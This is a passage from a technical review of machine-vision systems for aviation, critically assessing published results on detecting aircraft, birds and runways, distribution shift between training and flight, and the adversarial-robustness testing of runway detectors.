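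The table shows their results, some of which appear to come from footage of their own flight tests. The last column gives false positives per hour, converted from their false positives per image at ten frames a second.

| System | Precision | Recall per frame | Encounters detected | False boxes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, a general-purpose detector, with a simple tracker | 84% | 33% | 89% | 3,550 |
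| SiamMOT, the type of network used for the contest baseline | 98% | 43% | 94% | 180 |
| AirTrack without its second network | 95% | 48% | 95% | 400 |
| AirTrack with its second network | 99% | 46% | 96% | 65 |

A recall of 46 per cent is compatible with detecting 96 per cent of encounters. Ghosh and colleagues count an encounter as detected if the system tracks the other aircraft for at least three seconds before it comes within 2,000 feet (610 metres). A system can meet that condition even if it misses every frame in which the aircraft is small and distant. The encounter figure is more relevant to collision avoidance, provided 610 metres leaves enough time to turn.

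The hourly counts also depend on whether researchers count false boxes or false alarms. SiamMOT produced 180 false boxes an hour here but only 0.61 false alarms an hour in the contest. One false track that lasts ten seconds can contribute a hundred false boxes, and the versions and settings of SiamMOT probably differed too.

AirTrack's second network filters out false detections in the same way as the one in Kapoor and colleagues' drone system. It removed more than 80 per cent of the false boxes and reduced recall by only 1.4 percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues trained it on the detector's mistakes. They also drew a quarter of the detector's training crops from places where earlier versions had raised false alarms, because randomly chosen sky contains few of the shapes that cause them.

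### How far away the detector works

The same team flew the system on a Cessna 182 among ordinary traffic near airports, and on a drone that flew towards a Bell 407 helicopter. The drone and the helicopter started at opposite ends of a runway, at different altitudes, and broke off to the right as they approached each other. The researchers labelled the footage by hand. People can't label an aircraft they don't notice, so hand labelling can make recall look better than it is.

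Ghosh and colleagues judged whether the range was sufficient using a small-drone standard from ASTM, an American standards organisation. It requires at least a 95 per cent probability of tracking the other aircraft at a minimum distance, which depends on the drone's speed and how sharply it can turn. The standard does not define how to calculate that probability, so they used recall, which stayed above 95 per cent out to 700 metres on the Amazon data.

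AirTrack meets or nearly meets the distance needed by two of the five drone types the researchers list. A drone that flies at 90 knots and turns at 21 degrees a second needs 666 metres. One that flies at 60 knots and turns at 31.5 degrees a second needs 703 metres. AirTrack falls 3 metres short of this, but the researchers count the requirement as met. The other three types need between 963 and 1,222 metres. The claim that AirTrack satisfies the standard, which rests on the developers' own assessment, therefore holds only for drones that can turn sharply.

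The result does not apply to faster aircraft. At the closing speed of 120 metres per second used in the earlier example, two aircraft would cover the 700 metres between them in 5.8 seconds. TCAS allows the pilot five seconds to respond to an advisory, which would leave less than a second for the manoeuvre.

An earlier study, *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (James, Ford and Molloy, 2019), reports a longer range for a harder task, detecting aircraft against the ground in head-on encounters. When the system required an aircraft to be present in 31 successive frames before reporting it, the mean detection range in ten encounters was 1,560 metres, with no false alarms. Requiring only 16 frames increased the range but produced 48 false alarms an hour.

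This mean is not comparable with AirTrack's 700 metres, because many aircraft may be detected at ranges shorter than the mean. The standard error of 109 metres over ten encounters implies a standard deviation of about 345 metres. If the ranges follow a normal distribution, the system would detect 95 per cent of such aircraft by the time they were roughly 1,000 metres away, although ten encounters are too few for a firm estimate. The absence of false alarms is also hard to interpret without the length of the recording. If a detector raises none in ten hours, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 0.3 an hour.

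### Cropped photographs of aircraft, drones and birds

Most recent work on classifying airborne objects uses photographs in which the object is already the main subject. In *Towards Airborne Object Detection*, Chatterjee and Zaman (2026) shrank cropped images to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a network to distinguish airplanes, helicopters, drones and birds. They assembled their own image collection, using 70 per cent of it for training and 30 per cent for testing. The network classified 96 per cent of the test images correctly.

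That collection began with 10,279 images. Chatterjee and Zaman rotated, shifted and flipped them to produce 26,152, with equal numbers in each class. The 428 bird photographs became 6,538, or about 15 versions of each. They do not state whether they made these versions before dividing the data. If they did, variants of one photograph could have ended up in both the training and test images.

Chatterjee and Zaman also tested the network on another dataset, with classes for airplanes, helicopters, drones and "UAVs", where it scored 83 per cent. But 7,046 of the 8,458 images are labelled "UAV", so a program that labelled every image "UAV" would score about the same. They attribute the confusion between classes to poor image quality and very small objects.

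*AOD 4*, a dataset of 22,516 images of the same four kinds of object, adds night, rain, snow and terrain backgrounds. Chatterjee and Zaman cite a small network by Puduru and colleagues that classified 97 per cent of the images correctly. This result is encouraging because the scenes are varied, but the network only had to classify each image.

Bird species fly differently, so a system that predicts a bird's path can make use of its species. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (Varnousfaderani, Shihab and King, 2026) starts from the 33 species most often involved in bird strikes in the United States. It drops six for lack of photographs and merges three pairs that look alike, leaving 24 classes. The paper proposes cameras alongside the bird-tracking radars at airports, so it concerns warnings from the ground more than detection from the cockpit.

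They used 80 per cent of the photographs for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing. Their network separated birds from aircraft without error on 240 test photographs of each. A second network, which chose between the 24 kinds of bird and aircraft, was right 92.8 per cent of the time on 20 test photographs per class. It recognised all 20 aircraft but labelled one bird as an aircraft.

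The same researchers then degraded the test photographs of birds. Heavy artificial rain reduced the accuracy of species identification from over 92 per cent to about 60 per cent, and heavy artificial snow reduced it to between 32 and 51 per cent, depending on the size of the bird. The paper gives the same three accuracy figures for heavy rain and for strong camera noise, so one set may be a copying error. Reducing the brightness to 30 per cent hardly affected the results, but this is a mild test of darkness because a real camera at dusk also records more noise and blur.

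Image size may explain much of the difference between these studies. Chatterjee and Zaman found that ResNet-50, a widely used network, confused all four of their classes at 32 by 32 pixels. Varnousfaderani and colleagues got their perfect score with a close relative of ResNet-50 at 512 by 512 pixels, though on different photographs. Through the previous section's example lens, a goose with a 1.5-metre wingspan would span 512 pixels at about 12 metres and 32 pixels at about 190 metres. An aircraft approaching at 60 metres per second covers 12 metres in a fifth of a second, so high accuracy on detailed photographs is little evidence that a network could identify a bird from a cockpit camera in time to avoid it.

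Birds are much harder to detect in full frames. Chatterjee and Zaman describe a dataset by Fujii, Akita and Ukita with 34,467 birds in 21,837 images taken from drones, on which even the best detectors of 2021 performed poorly.

### Typical errors

When an aircraft covers only part of a pixel, the camera mixes its brightness with that of the background. Suppose the aircraft is 40 levels darker than the sky on a 256-level scale. If it fills a quarter of the pixel, the pixel darkens by only 10 levels, a change that noise or a wisp of cloud can easily produce. A larger network can't recover the missing detail, but it can compare several frames or use more of the surroundings. AirTrack therefore works at full resolution and takes in two successive frames at a time.

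**Low contrast against terrain.** Fields, roofs and roads produce many of the small edges and dots that would indicate an aircraft in a clear sky. AirTrack's recall was 59 per cent above the horizon and 36 per cent below it, where it also produced about twice as many false boxes per image. These figures are consistent with its overall recall of 46 per cent only if more than half of the test objects were below the horizon. In the whole dataset, 19 per cent of objects are below the horizon, so the researchers probably used a different selection of images for each comparison.

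**Glare.** Cima and colleagues note that a camera blinded by the sun loses detail on the object itself, as well as any contrast lost around it. It is hard to tell from the published trials how often this causes a miss. Only 5 per cent of the Amazon sequences, about eight hours in total, have poor visibility, and Ghosh and colleagues do not report their results separately by visibility.

Many detectors look for objects that move against the background, but motion helps them least with the most dangerous traffic. With the example lens, an aircraft 3 kilometres away that crosses the view at 60 metres per second shifts by about 80 pixels a second. An aircraft on a steady collision course stays in the same place against the sky and grows by about half a pixel a second. A test that consists mostly of crossing aircraft will therefore overstate performance, so the large share of potential collisions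 in Amazon's data is a strength.

**Detectors can confuse birds with drones.** At a kilometre, a gull and a drone that are both 1.2 metres wide each span about five pixels, too few to show feathers or rotors. Flapping may help distinguish them over several frames, but a soaring bird hardly flaps. The wrong label does little harm if the system warns of both. However, some developers may prefer to suppress bird alerts because they would be constant, and the system would then give no warning of a drone it had labelled as a bird.

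### The traffic cones

Cima and colleagues report that traffic cones were "consistently detected as helicopters" by a Daedalean network trained to detect aircraft.

They suggest that the training images may explain this. The images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a tapered, cone-like mast. The network may have learned to treat that triangular shape as strong evidence of a helicopter, which would have been correct for nearly every training image. This remains a hypothesis, since they do not describe an experiment that confirms it.

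A developer could test this explanation by covering parts of the image. Cima and colleagues demonstrate the method on real helicopters by sliding a plain rectangle across the picture and recording how far the network's helicopter score drops at each position. If covering the mast of an R66 lowered the score far more than covering its cabin or tail, that would support the explanation. The developer could also paint the mast out of the training images, retrain the network and check whether it still reports cones.

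Adding labelled cones to the training data would probably fix this error, but it would not show which other objects the network misclassifies as aircraft. A test set without cones would not have exposed the problem. The rule that suppresses output below 300 feet helps only partly, because a cone 75 centimetres tall can still appear up to 30 pixels high from 100 metres away, larger than many of the aircraft in Amazon's recordings.

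The tracker doesn't solve the problem either. The network makes the same mistake in every frame, so the tracker would confirm a cone as readily as a real helicopter.

### From a benchmark score to false alarms per hour

Cima and colleagues' example system processes one frame a second and divides each frame into 54 tiles, or 194,400 tiles an hour. If the network reports an object in one empty tile in 10,000, it classifies 99.99 per cent of empty tiles correctly but still produces about 19 false alarms an hour before tracking, or 117 at six frames a second. To stay within the contest's limit of 0.5 an hour without a tracker, even at one frame a second, the network could make only one such error in about 389,000 tiles.

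The next table compares the same network's performance on a typical balanced test set and in an hour of flight in which one aircraft is visible for 30 seconds, assuming 95 per cent recall in both cases.

| | Balanced test set | One hour of flight |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles with an aircraft | 10,000 | 30 |
| Empty tiles | 10,000 | 194,370 |
| Correct detections | 9,500 | 28.5 |
| False alarms | 1 | 19.4 |
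| Precision | 99.99% | 59% |

The network is the same in both columns. Precision falls because most tiles seen in flight contain no aircraft. AirTrack's 99 per cent precision would also fall on most flights, because they encounter far less traffic than Amazon's recordings contain. If one frame in a hundred contained an aircraft, and recall and false boxes per image stayed the same, its precision would be about 72 per cent.

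If each of these false alarms were independent of the last, a tracker that requires three detections in a row would remove nearly all of them. The chance of three in the same tile would be one in a trillion, or about one false track in five million flight hours. But the ranked contest entries raised a false alarm every two or three hours. Independent errors can't explain that rate after any reasonable tracking, so many of the errors must persist from frame to frame, as with the cones.

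Recall has a similar weakness as a measure of safety, because it counts a miss at two kilometres the same as one at 500 metres. *AVOIDDS* (2023) addresses this with a simulator that places two aircraft on paths drawn from a statistical model of close encounters. A trained detector looks for the other aircraft in the simulated images, and the score is the number of encounters that end in a near mid-air collision. This score emphasises the misses that lead to near collisions, but it still depends on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones.

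### Comparison with human pilots

An advisory camera doesn't have to be perfect if it finds traffic that pilots overlook. Pilots do overlook traffic. Katz and colleagues write that visual "see and avoid" soon proved insufficient, and they date the first recorded mid-air collision to 1910. But past collisions don't show what share of aircraft pilots spot or how far away they spot them.

AIcrowd scored only software, and Ghosh and colleagues did not ask pilots to look for the same aircraft. It would therefore be unfair to compare AirTrack's 96 per cent of encounters, or the contest winner's 95 per cent, with a general impression of how well pilots keep a lookout.

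A fair comparison would test pilots and the camera in the same encounters, with the same field of view and detection deadline. The pilots would do ordinary cockpit work and get no warning of traffic, because people search differently when they expect an aircraft. The researchers would have to count false reports from both. They would also need to use the other aircraft's recorded position as the reference, because labels drawn on the camera's images omit any aircraft the camera failed to capture.

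The most important measure for an advisory system is how many of the aircraft missed by the pilot the camera detects. If both tend to miss the same ones, such as a white glider against bright cloud, the camera adds less than would be expected from its detection rate. A camera with modest recall could still help a great deal if the pilot misses traffic mainly while looking at the instruments.

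## Detecting runways, obstacles and weather: measured accuracy and the gap between training and flight

A runway is easier to detect than a glider because it is large and stationary, has standard markings, and is at a location recorded in a database. But a landing system also has to calculate the aircraft's position from the image, often at airports where nobody has collected training images. The images it receives in flight may therefore differ from those it was trained on, which is known as distribution shift. Runway studies have measured how much accuracy a network can lose from this shift.

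### From the outline of a runway to a position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage design based on Daedalean's. An object detector draws a box around the runway. A second network finds the runway's corners or edges in a crop of the image around that box. A geometric calculation, which needs no learned component, then converts these into the aircraft's position and orientation.

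Position and orientation involve six unknowns, so the second network has to measure at least six quantities. It estimates the two coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's sidelines would meet if extended. It also estimates three angles, including the one between the sidelines, and the distance in the image from the vanishing point to the threshold, the near end of the runway. Daedalean decided against using only the runway's four corners because trees or weather can hide them and a small error in one can cause a large error in altitude.

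As with aircraft, the picture alone doesn't reveal the scale, so the system looks up the runway's width *W* in a database. If the lens has a focal length of *f* pixels and the threshold appears *w* pixels wide, the distance *d* and its approximate error are

$$
d=\frac{fW}{w},\qquad \Delta d\approx\frac{d^2}{fW}\,\Delta w
$$

The error grows with the square of the distance. Height *h* follows from the angle between the sidelines. For an aircraft on the runway's centreline with its wings level, each sideline leans away from the vertical in the image by an angle φ, where

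$$
\tan\varphi=\frac{W}{2h}
$$

At greater heights, this angle is narrower and a small error in it matters more. The table gives the results of both formulas for the earlier 60-degree example lens, on an aircraft descending at 3 degrees towards the threshold of a runway 30 metres wide and 1,000 metres long.

| Distance to threshold | Threshold width in image | Distance error if the width is wrong by one pixel | Height | Height error if one corner is a pixel too far sideways |
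|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 37 pixels | 81 m | 157 m | 15 m |
| 1,000 m | 111 pixels | 9 m | 52 m | 0.9 m |
| 500 m | 223 pixels | 2 m | 26 m | 0.2 m |

Daedalean's software enlarges the detector's box to three times its size and rescales the result to 128 by 128 pixels for the second network, so the runway spans about 43 pixels of the crop at any distance. The second network therefore loses some of the benefit of the camera's sharper view close to the runway. At 500 metres, an error of one pixel in the crop corresponds to a distance error of about 12 metres. A network can locate an edge to a fraction of a pixel, and a Kalman filter smooths the results over time, but smoothing doesn't remove an error that has the same sign in every frame.

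### Flight tests in Florida

The FAA and Daedalean studied this system together from September 2020 to September 2021. The FAA released the report in May 2022, according to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*. Daedalean wrote the report and analysed the results, while FAA staff observed the test flights from on board.

On 31 March 2021, the team flew a Cessna 182 with a 12-megapixel camera under the wing. The software ran on board in real time, but the computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds. Between detections, the software extrapolated the runway's position in the image.

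| Runway | Landings in the training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4, in clear weather | Guidance on all, with brief losses during deliberate sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4, in clear weather | Guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3, with low sun and severe glare | Guidance on all |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7, around and after sunset | Guidance on all, starting later as the light faded |
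| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 2 final landings, one by day and one in near darkness | Guidance by day, no detection in near darkness |

On the first approach, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. The GPS positions had an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, so the comparison can't confirm that the error was smaller than that.

In the two failures at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never established a track on the intended one. It detected that its estimates were too uncertain and withheld guidance. In another case, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway while the aircraft was cruising between airports.

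On one approach to Vero Beach 12R, the database had a slightly wrong runway width, so the system underestimated both distance and altitude. Both estimates scale with the width, *W*, so their ratio hardly changed. The glide-slope reading stayed within 0.3 degrees, and a pilot watching only that reading wouldn't have noticed the error.

On the last landing, FAA pilots could see the runway but the system could not detect it. The camera's fixed aperture and maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds made its images darker than the pilots' view. That landing was outside the operational design domain (ODD), which requires the sun to be at least 5 degrees above the horizon. However, the system did give guidance on other approaches after sunset, which were also outside the ODD. The component meant to detect unfamiliar images was not yet working, so nothing stopped the system from operating in conditions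 where its accuracy had not been measured.

The network's training data included neither Vero Beach runway, and the system gave guidance on five of those seven approaches. Even if the approaches were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 29 to 96 per cent. Both runways are at one airport, on the same stretch of coast where the team had recorded about 40 training landings, so this was a mild test of how the system handles unfamiliar surroundings.

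### Familiar and unfamiliar runways

Daedalean's development data consisted of more than 200,000 hand-labelled images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, plus 30,000 synthetic ones. The company kept random frames, all images from some landings and all images from some runways out of training. The table shows errors in two of the six quantities. Each cell gives the median error, then the value that 95 per cent of errors fall below.

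| Images kept out of training | Vertical position of the vanishing point | Angle between the sidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames from training flights | 1.6 / 16.8 pixels | 0.4° / 1.8° |
| Whole landings at Valkaria, Florida | 1.3 / 6.4 pixels | 0.4° / 1.1° |
| Whole landings at Brno, Czech Republic | 6.2 / 52.8 pixels | 0.9° / 1.9° |
| Runways absent from training | 16.8 / 292.4 pixels | 1.7° / 6.6° |

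The median error in the vanishing point's height was about ten times larger on unfamiliar runways than on random frames. By the formula above, a 0.4-degree error in the angle between the sidelines would make the altitude estimate wrong by about 6 metres at 3 kilometres, and a 1.7-degree error would make it wrong by 20 to 30 metres. The errors on unfamiliar runways were also biased, and a filter can't average out bias. Daedalean concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways.

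These figures come from a partly trained network still in development. They may be somewhat optimistic, because Daedalean used the same validation images to compare versions of the network and had no separate test set. The Brno result shows that even a new landing on a familiar runway can produce errors several times larger than those estimated from random frames.

Daedalean then estimated what statistical guarantee such measurements could support. It left out one runway because the errors there were biased, probably for lack of training data, so the guarantee doesn't cover the kind of runway that caused the most trouble. The company also assumed, as an example, that a million test images would give the same results as the validation set.

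Collecting those million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks. But Daedalean found that errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames, so a million frames would contain only about 55,000 independent measurements. If those all came from a few airports, they would still show little about the network's accuracy at a new one.

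### Simulated airports and the LARD datasets

Simulators can provide many more runways at far lower cost. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, released a public set of images of runways seen on approach, and software that generates such images and labels the runway corners automatically. Most of the images are synthetic views from Google Earth. The rest are hand-labelled frames from real landings, about 1,800 of them taken from YouTube videos, according to Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*.

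The first version covered only airports with a single runway, although about 80 per cent of commercial traffic uses airports with two or more. Some of its simulated approaches were also unrealistic. For the second version, Bougacha and colleagues started from the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor imagery, leaving 260. They produced about 110,000 images from 280 to 6,000 metres before the threshold. At the longest distance, a runway 45 metres wide covers about seven pixels.

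The images come from three map services (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). The same coordinates can mark points several metres apart in different programs, which is enough to make a label useless. The researchers trained another detector to find the striped threshold markings in overhead views and used it to correct the runway coordinates for each source. Similar errors can occur when a real airport repaints its markings and the database keeps the old position.

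Half of the airports were used for training and half for testing. A detector trained only on runways within the ODD reached an average precision of 97 per cent on test runways within the ODD, when a correct box needed an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. Average precision fell to 81 per cent when the required IoU was 0.75. Inexact boxes matter less in a system like Daedalean's, which enlarges the box before the second network measures the runway. LARD 2.0 tests only the detector, so it doesn't show how accurate the final position would be.

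The test images also contained 8,178 runways seen from just outside the permitted approach path. The same detector found 57 per cent of them. Another version, trained with such borderline cases, found 95 per cent, but it scored only 87 per cent within the ODD, compared with 97 per cent for the first, because the scoring counted its correct detections of borderline runways as false alarms. Bougacha and colleagues therefore propose a score that counts borderline runways only where this improves the result, and both versions reach about 97 per cent on it. The new score removes an unfair penalty, but it no longer shows whether the system avoids reporting runways seen from outside the permitted approach path, which may matter if it has to choose between parallel runways.

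The researchers then trained eleven detectors on different combinations of the five image sources. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. Of the single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth transferred best, but the detector trained on all five sources had the highest average score. This is good evidence for mixing sources. However, every test image was synthetic and showed good weather, so the experiment measures the gap between simulators and does not show how the detectors would perform with a real camera.

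### Airbus's trials and the loss of accuracy at night

Airbus has worked on vision-based landing since 2018, when it launched its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL). The project equipped a test airliner with sensors and computers to test whether image recognition could work without ground-based landing aids. Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that the developers chose a CNN because hand-written rules for finding runway features were too unreliable outside controlled conditions.

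In 2020, Airbus followed ATTOL with DragonFly, which covered automated emergency operations and help for pilots. Auto'Mate combined similar camera technology with laser ranging and satellite positioning for air-to-air refuelling. Optimate, launched in 2023, put an A350 cockpit on a road vehicle and is due to end with an automated gate-to-gate flight on an A350 test aircraft.

Airbus announced that it would demonstrate its Vision Landing Application at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026. The application analyses runway features from onboard cameras in real time and is meant to give the pilots or the autopilot an additional, independent source of position. Airbus says the technology is far from commercial certification, and its announcement contains no accuracy figures.

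Chigot and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, give figures for real photographs from a private set taken by a camera-equipped aircraft at 27 American airports. They trained detectors on 1,000 daytime photographs from 19 of these airports, on 10,000 simulated images from X-Plane 12 covering 199 airports around the world, or on both. They tested the detectors on 200 daytime and 200 night photographs from the remaining eight airports, which were absent from all the training sets. The detectors ran on stored images, so the study did not test whether they could process images fast enough in flight.

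The table shows average precision, averaged over required IoU values from 0.5 to 0.95. The score falls when boxes fit poorly as well as when the detector misses runways, so a score of 43 doesn't mean that the detector missed 57 per cent of them.

| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, half day and half night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
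| Real and synthetic, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Real and synthetic, with domain adaptation | 67.5 | 43.8 |

A detector trained only on real daytime images scored about three quarters lower at night. Night images show mainly the lights along a runway's edges rather than the surface and markings visible by day. A person can still recognise the runway at once from its overall shape, which stays the same, but a network that has learned to rely on texture and colour may fail to detect it.

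Synthetic night images helped greatly, although the detector still scored 23 points lower at night than by day after the mixed training. The study gives no night result for a detector trained only on synthetic daytime images, so some of the improvement may have come from having ten times as many images and far more airports, rather than from the night scenes.

Domain adaptation adds a term to the training loss that penalises the network for representing real and synthetic runways differently:

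$$
L=L_{\text{detection}}+\lambda L_{\text{alignment}}
$$

Here λ controls the weight of the extra term, and Chigot and colleagues set it to 0.1. The method improved on plain mixing by less than one point in both conditions. With 200 images from eight airports, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because the researchers calculated them from GPS positions rather than drawing them by hand.

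The results for X-Plane seem to conflict. Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector trained only on X-Plane images did poorly on other synthetic images, while Chigot and colleagues found that one trained that way did about as well on real daytime photographs as one trained on real photographs. But the two groups used different detectors, and Chigot and colleagues' was pretrained on a large general collection of real photographs. Their set of real runway images was also small and repetitive, so the detector trained on it was easy to match. Scores on other simulators, good or poor, may therefore be a bad guide to performance with a real camera.

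### Rain, fog, snow and dirt

Night changes how a runway looks, but rain, fog and dirt can also hide it completely, which training cannot fix. Daedalean therefore limits operation to visibility of more than 4 kilometres and runways whose centreline markings are not covered by snow. Even within those limits, its data contained too few images taken in poor weather.

The losses in accuracy can be large, as Varnousfaderani and colleagues found when they added artificial rain to photographs of birds. Such tests draw rain onto a finished picture, but real drops on a lens also bend light and blur parts of the image, so a network that works with artificial rain may still fail in real rain.

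Dirt on the lens stays in one part of the frame, and during a steady approach the runway also stays in roughly the same place in the frame. A smear over the threshold could therefore hide it throughout the landing. Seasonal changes such as snow or dry grass mostly affect the surroundings, so they matter more if the network has learned to use the background.

### Obstacles, landing sites and weather images

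Accuracy in detecting runways doesn't carry over to hazards near the ground, such as power lines. Through the example lens, a power line 2.5 centimetres thick is three pixels wide at about 31 metres, a distance that an aircraft flying at 120 knots covers in half a second. Even if Daedalean's network can analyse wires a few pixels wide, as Gouverneur claims, it would give almost no warning of a single wire of this size. To be useful, a detector has to find wires much less than a pixel wide by combining faint traces along their length, or find the pylons instead.

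Airbus wants its onboard video processing to identify moving obstacles as well as runways and taxiways. A vehicle on a runway is much larger than a wire, but vehicles, animals and debris have no standard shape, so a training set can include many examples and still not include the one that appears in flight.

An emergency landing site has no standard markings and no entry in a runway database, so the system lacks the known width that sets the scale in runway detection. It needs another source of distance information, such as a laser or a terrain map. A field that looks flat may contain a ditch or soft ground that no image from above would show. A helicopter can also cause a distribution shift itself, because its rotors can raise dust or snow that covers the landing zone in the last few seconds.

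Weather images are harder to label than runway images. Two people can agree on the edge of a runway to within a few pixels, but a storm has no sharp edge, and its label depends on how much rain or turbulence counts as dangerous. Images from satellites or ground radar also reach the cockpit after a delay. A storm moving at 30 knots travels five nautical miles in ten minutes, so even a perfect classification may show the danger in the wrong place. The satellite cloud detectors described earlier ran on compact hardware with little loss of accuracy, but finding cloud in an image is simpler than predicting turbulence or icing along a route.

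### Reliance on incidental features

Training reinforces any pattern that lowers the loss, so a network can learn to detect an object by things that often appear near it. Daedalean's aircraft detector mistook traffic cones for helicopters, possibly for this reason. A runway network could similarly learn to rely on the hangars at its training airports, and it would score well until it was tested at an airport without hangars.

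Daedalean tested for this by blurring parts of the runway crops. One test moved a blurred 8-by-8-pixel square across the crop and recorded how much the calculated position changed each time. Another blurred either the runway or everything except the runway. The researchers used blurring because a black patch would be unlike anything in the training data, which could itself cause errors.

Blurring the runway usually caused much larger errors than blurring the background, and the network depended most on the runway's corners and lines and on the horizon. This suggests the network had mostly learned the right features. But on an approach to Buochs in Switzerland, it relied less on the corners and more on the surroundings as the runway came closer. Daedalean also marked periods of 8 to 20 seconds in approaches at Brno, Buochs and Valkaria for further study.

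Background features can be useful. The horizon helps establish the aircraft's orientation, and many runways have lights beside them that show whether an approaching aircraft is too high or too low. But haze or mountains can hide the horizon, and not every runway has the lights. A network that depends on these features may lose accuracy even when the runway itself is clearly visible.

The river with two bridges shows a limit of these tests. Its outline was so similar to a runway's that the detector may have been using the features its developers intended. Blurring can show which parts of an image matter to a network, but it can't identify everything else that has similar parts.

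### Remedies and their limits

**Augmentation** creates new training images by changing existing ones. Daedalean rotated and mirrored its images, changed their brightness and contrast, and simulated slightly different viewpoints, producing about 100 million training samples. These changes help with unusual angles and light, but they don't add any airports to the 14 in the dataset. They can also introduce errors. Daedalean's training images had random roll angles, while real aircraft usually approach with their wings level, and the company says this difference caused a small bias in the vertical position of the vanishing point.

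The amount of augmentation matters too. In an early experiment, Daedalean's runway detector memorised its training images and did badly on new ones. The developers simplified the network and added more augmentation, but it then did badly even on the training images. They reached the target only after further changes to the training settings.

**Mixing real and synthetic images** has the best measured support. In Chigot and colleagues' tests, it raised scores by about 8 points by day and 28 at night, though the best night score was still well below the day score. A simulator can also supply steep or badly aligned approaches that would be dangerous to fly, but it contains only the conditions its developers thought to model, and real images are still needed to test the trained network.

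**Coverage analysis** is used to find gaps in the data before they cause failures. Daedalean compared its images with the ODD and found too few with bad weather, desert surroundings or runways wider than 50 metres. It also measured coverage by dividing each of three position measurements into ten ranges. About 700 of the 1,000 possible combinations had images, and most of the empty ones represented dangerous approaches.

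The 70 per cent figure is generous, because a single image is enough to count a combination as covered. Reaching it also becomes much harder as the list of conditions grows. Dividing the six measurements of position and orientation into ten ranges each would give a million combinations, and Daedalean's 200,000 real images could cover at most a fifth of them, even before adding weather, season or time of day. The analysis can only count conditions that someone has listed, and a list of runway widths, sun angles and weather types would not have included a river with two bridges.

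## Attacks on the image and mathematical proofs of robustness

Daedalean's detector mistook a river for a runway by accident, but an attacker can deliberately search for misleading images. An adversarial input differs from an ordinary image by no more than a stated amount but makes the network give a wrong output. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* that many techniques find such inputs efficiently. Showing that none exist is much harder.

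The stated amount defines a perturbation set, which contains every image the change could produce. The most common set lets each pixel of an original image *x₀* vary independently by up to ε:

$$
\Omega_\varepsilon(x_0)=\{x : |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\}
$$

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.05, a pixel at level 100 on the usual 0 to 255 scale could take any value from about 87 to 113. An image in the set is adversarial if the network is right about *x₀* and wrong about that image. For an object detector, the error could be a missing box, an extra box or a box in the wrong place. Ordinary sensor noise could in principle produce an adversarial input, because the definition doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

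### Digital and physical attacks

A digital attack changes the image's pixel values after the camera has recorded them. The attacker needs access to the computer or to its connection with the camera. Someone with that access could often blank the picture or alter the list of detections instead. Preventing digital attacks is therefore mainly an information security problem.

A physical attack changes the scene or the light, for example with a painted pattern, a printed patch, a projected image or a light that blinds the camera. It needs no access to the aircraft, but it has to work through the lens, at changing distances and angles. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the output, while one without them has to try images and observe the results.

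*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to adversarial attacks as one of three challenges for runway detection. In a recent Airbus study, *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested a complete landing system, though with digital changes that imitate flight conditions. The system used a network to find a runway's four corners and calculated the aircraft's position from them. They took 100 images from the LARD 2.0 dataset, rotated them as if the aircraft had rolled, changed the contrast, and searched for the combination that caused the largest position error. They counted an error above 1,000 metres as a failure and recorded an error of 5,000 metres if the network did not detect the runway.

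They compared three ways of searching. The first used the network's weights to calculate which change would increase the error, and the second tried changes at random. The third, GeoRobust, needed only the system's output. It divides the range of possible changes into smaller and smaller regions and concentrates on those that could still contain the worst case. GeoRobust found the most failures, while the weight-based search did no better than the random one. With up to 10 degrees of roll and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, the median error found by the weight-based search levelled off at about 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing per image. A developer who tested only with the weight-based search would therefore have overestimated the system's robustness.

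Within about 2,600 metres of the runway, GeoRobust needed roll angles of around 15 degrees to make the system fail on more than 90 per cent of images, and around 30 degrees at longer distances. Theau and Ducoffe associate 10 to 15 degrees with heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres, so an aircraft could reach such an angle without any attacker. Their failure limit of 1,000 metres is lenient, since it is nearly 40 per cent of the distance at 2,600 metres. A stricter limit would produce more failures, especially as the median error was already about 200 metres on unaltered images.

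Because the study altered stored images, it gives no success rate for a painted pattern or a light in front of a real camera.

### How serious the threat is

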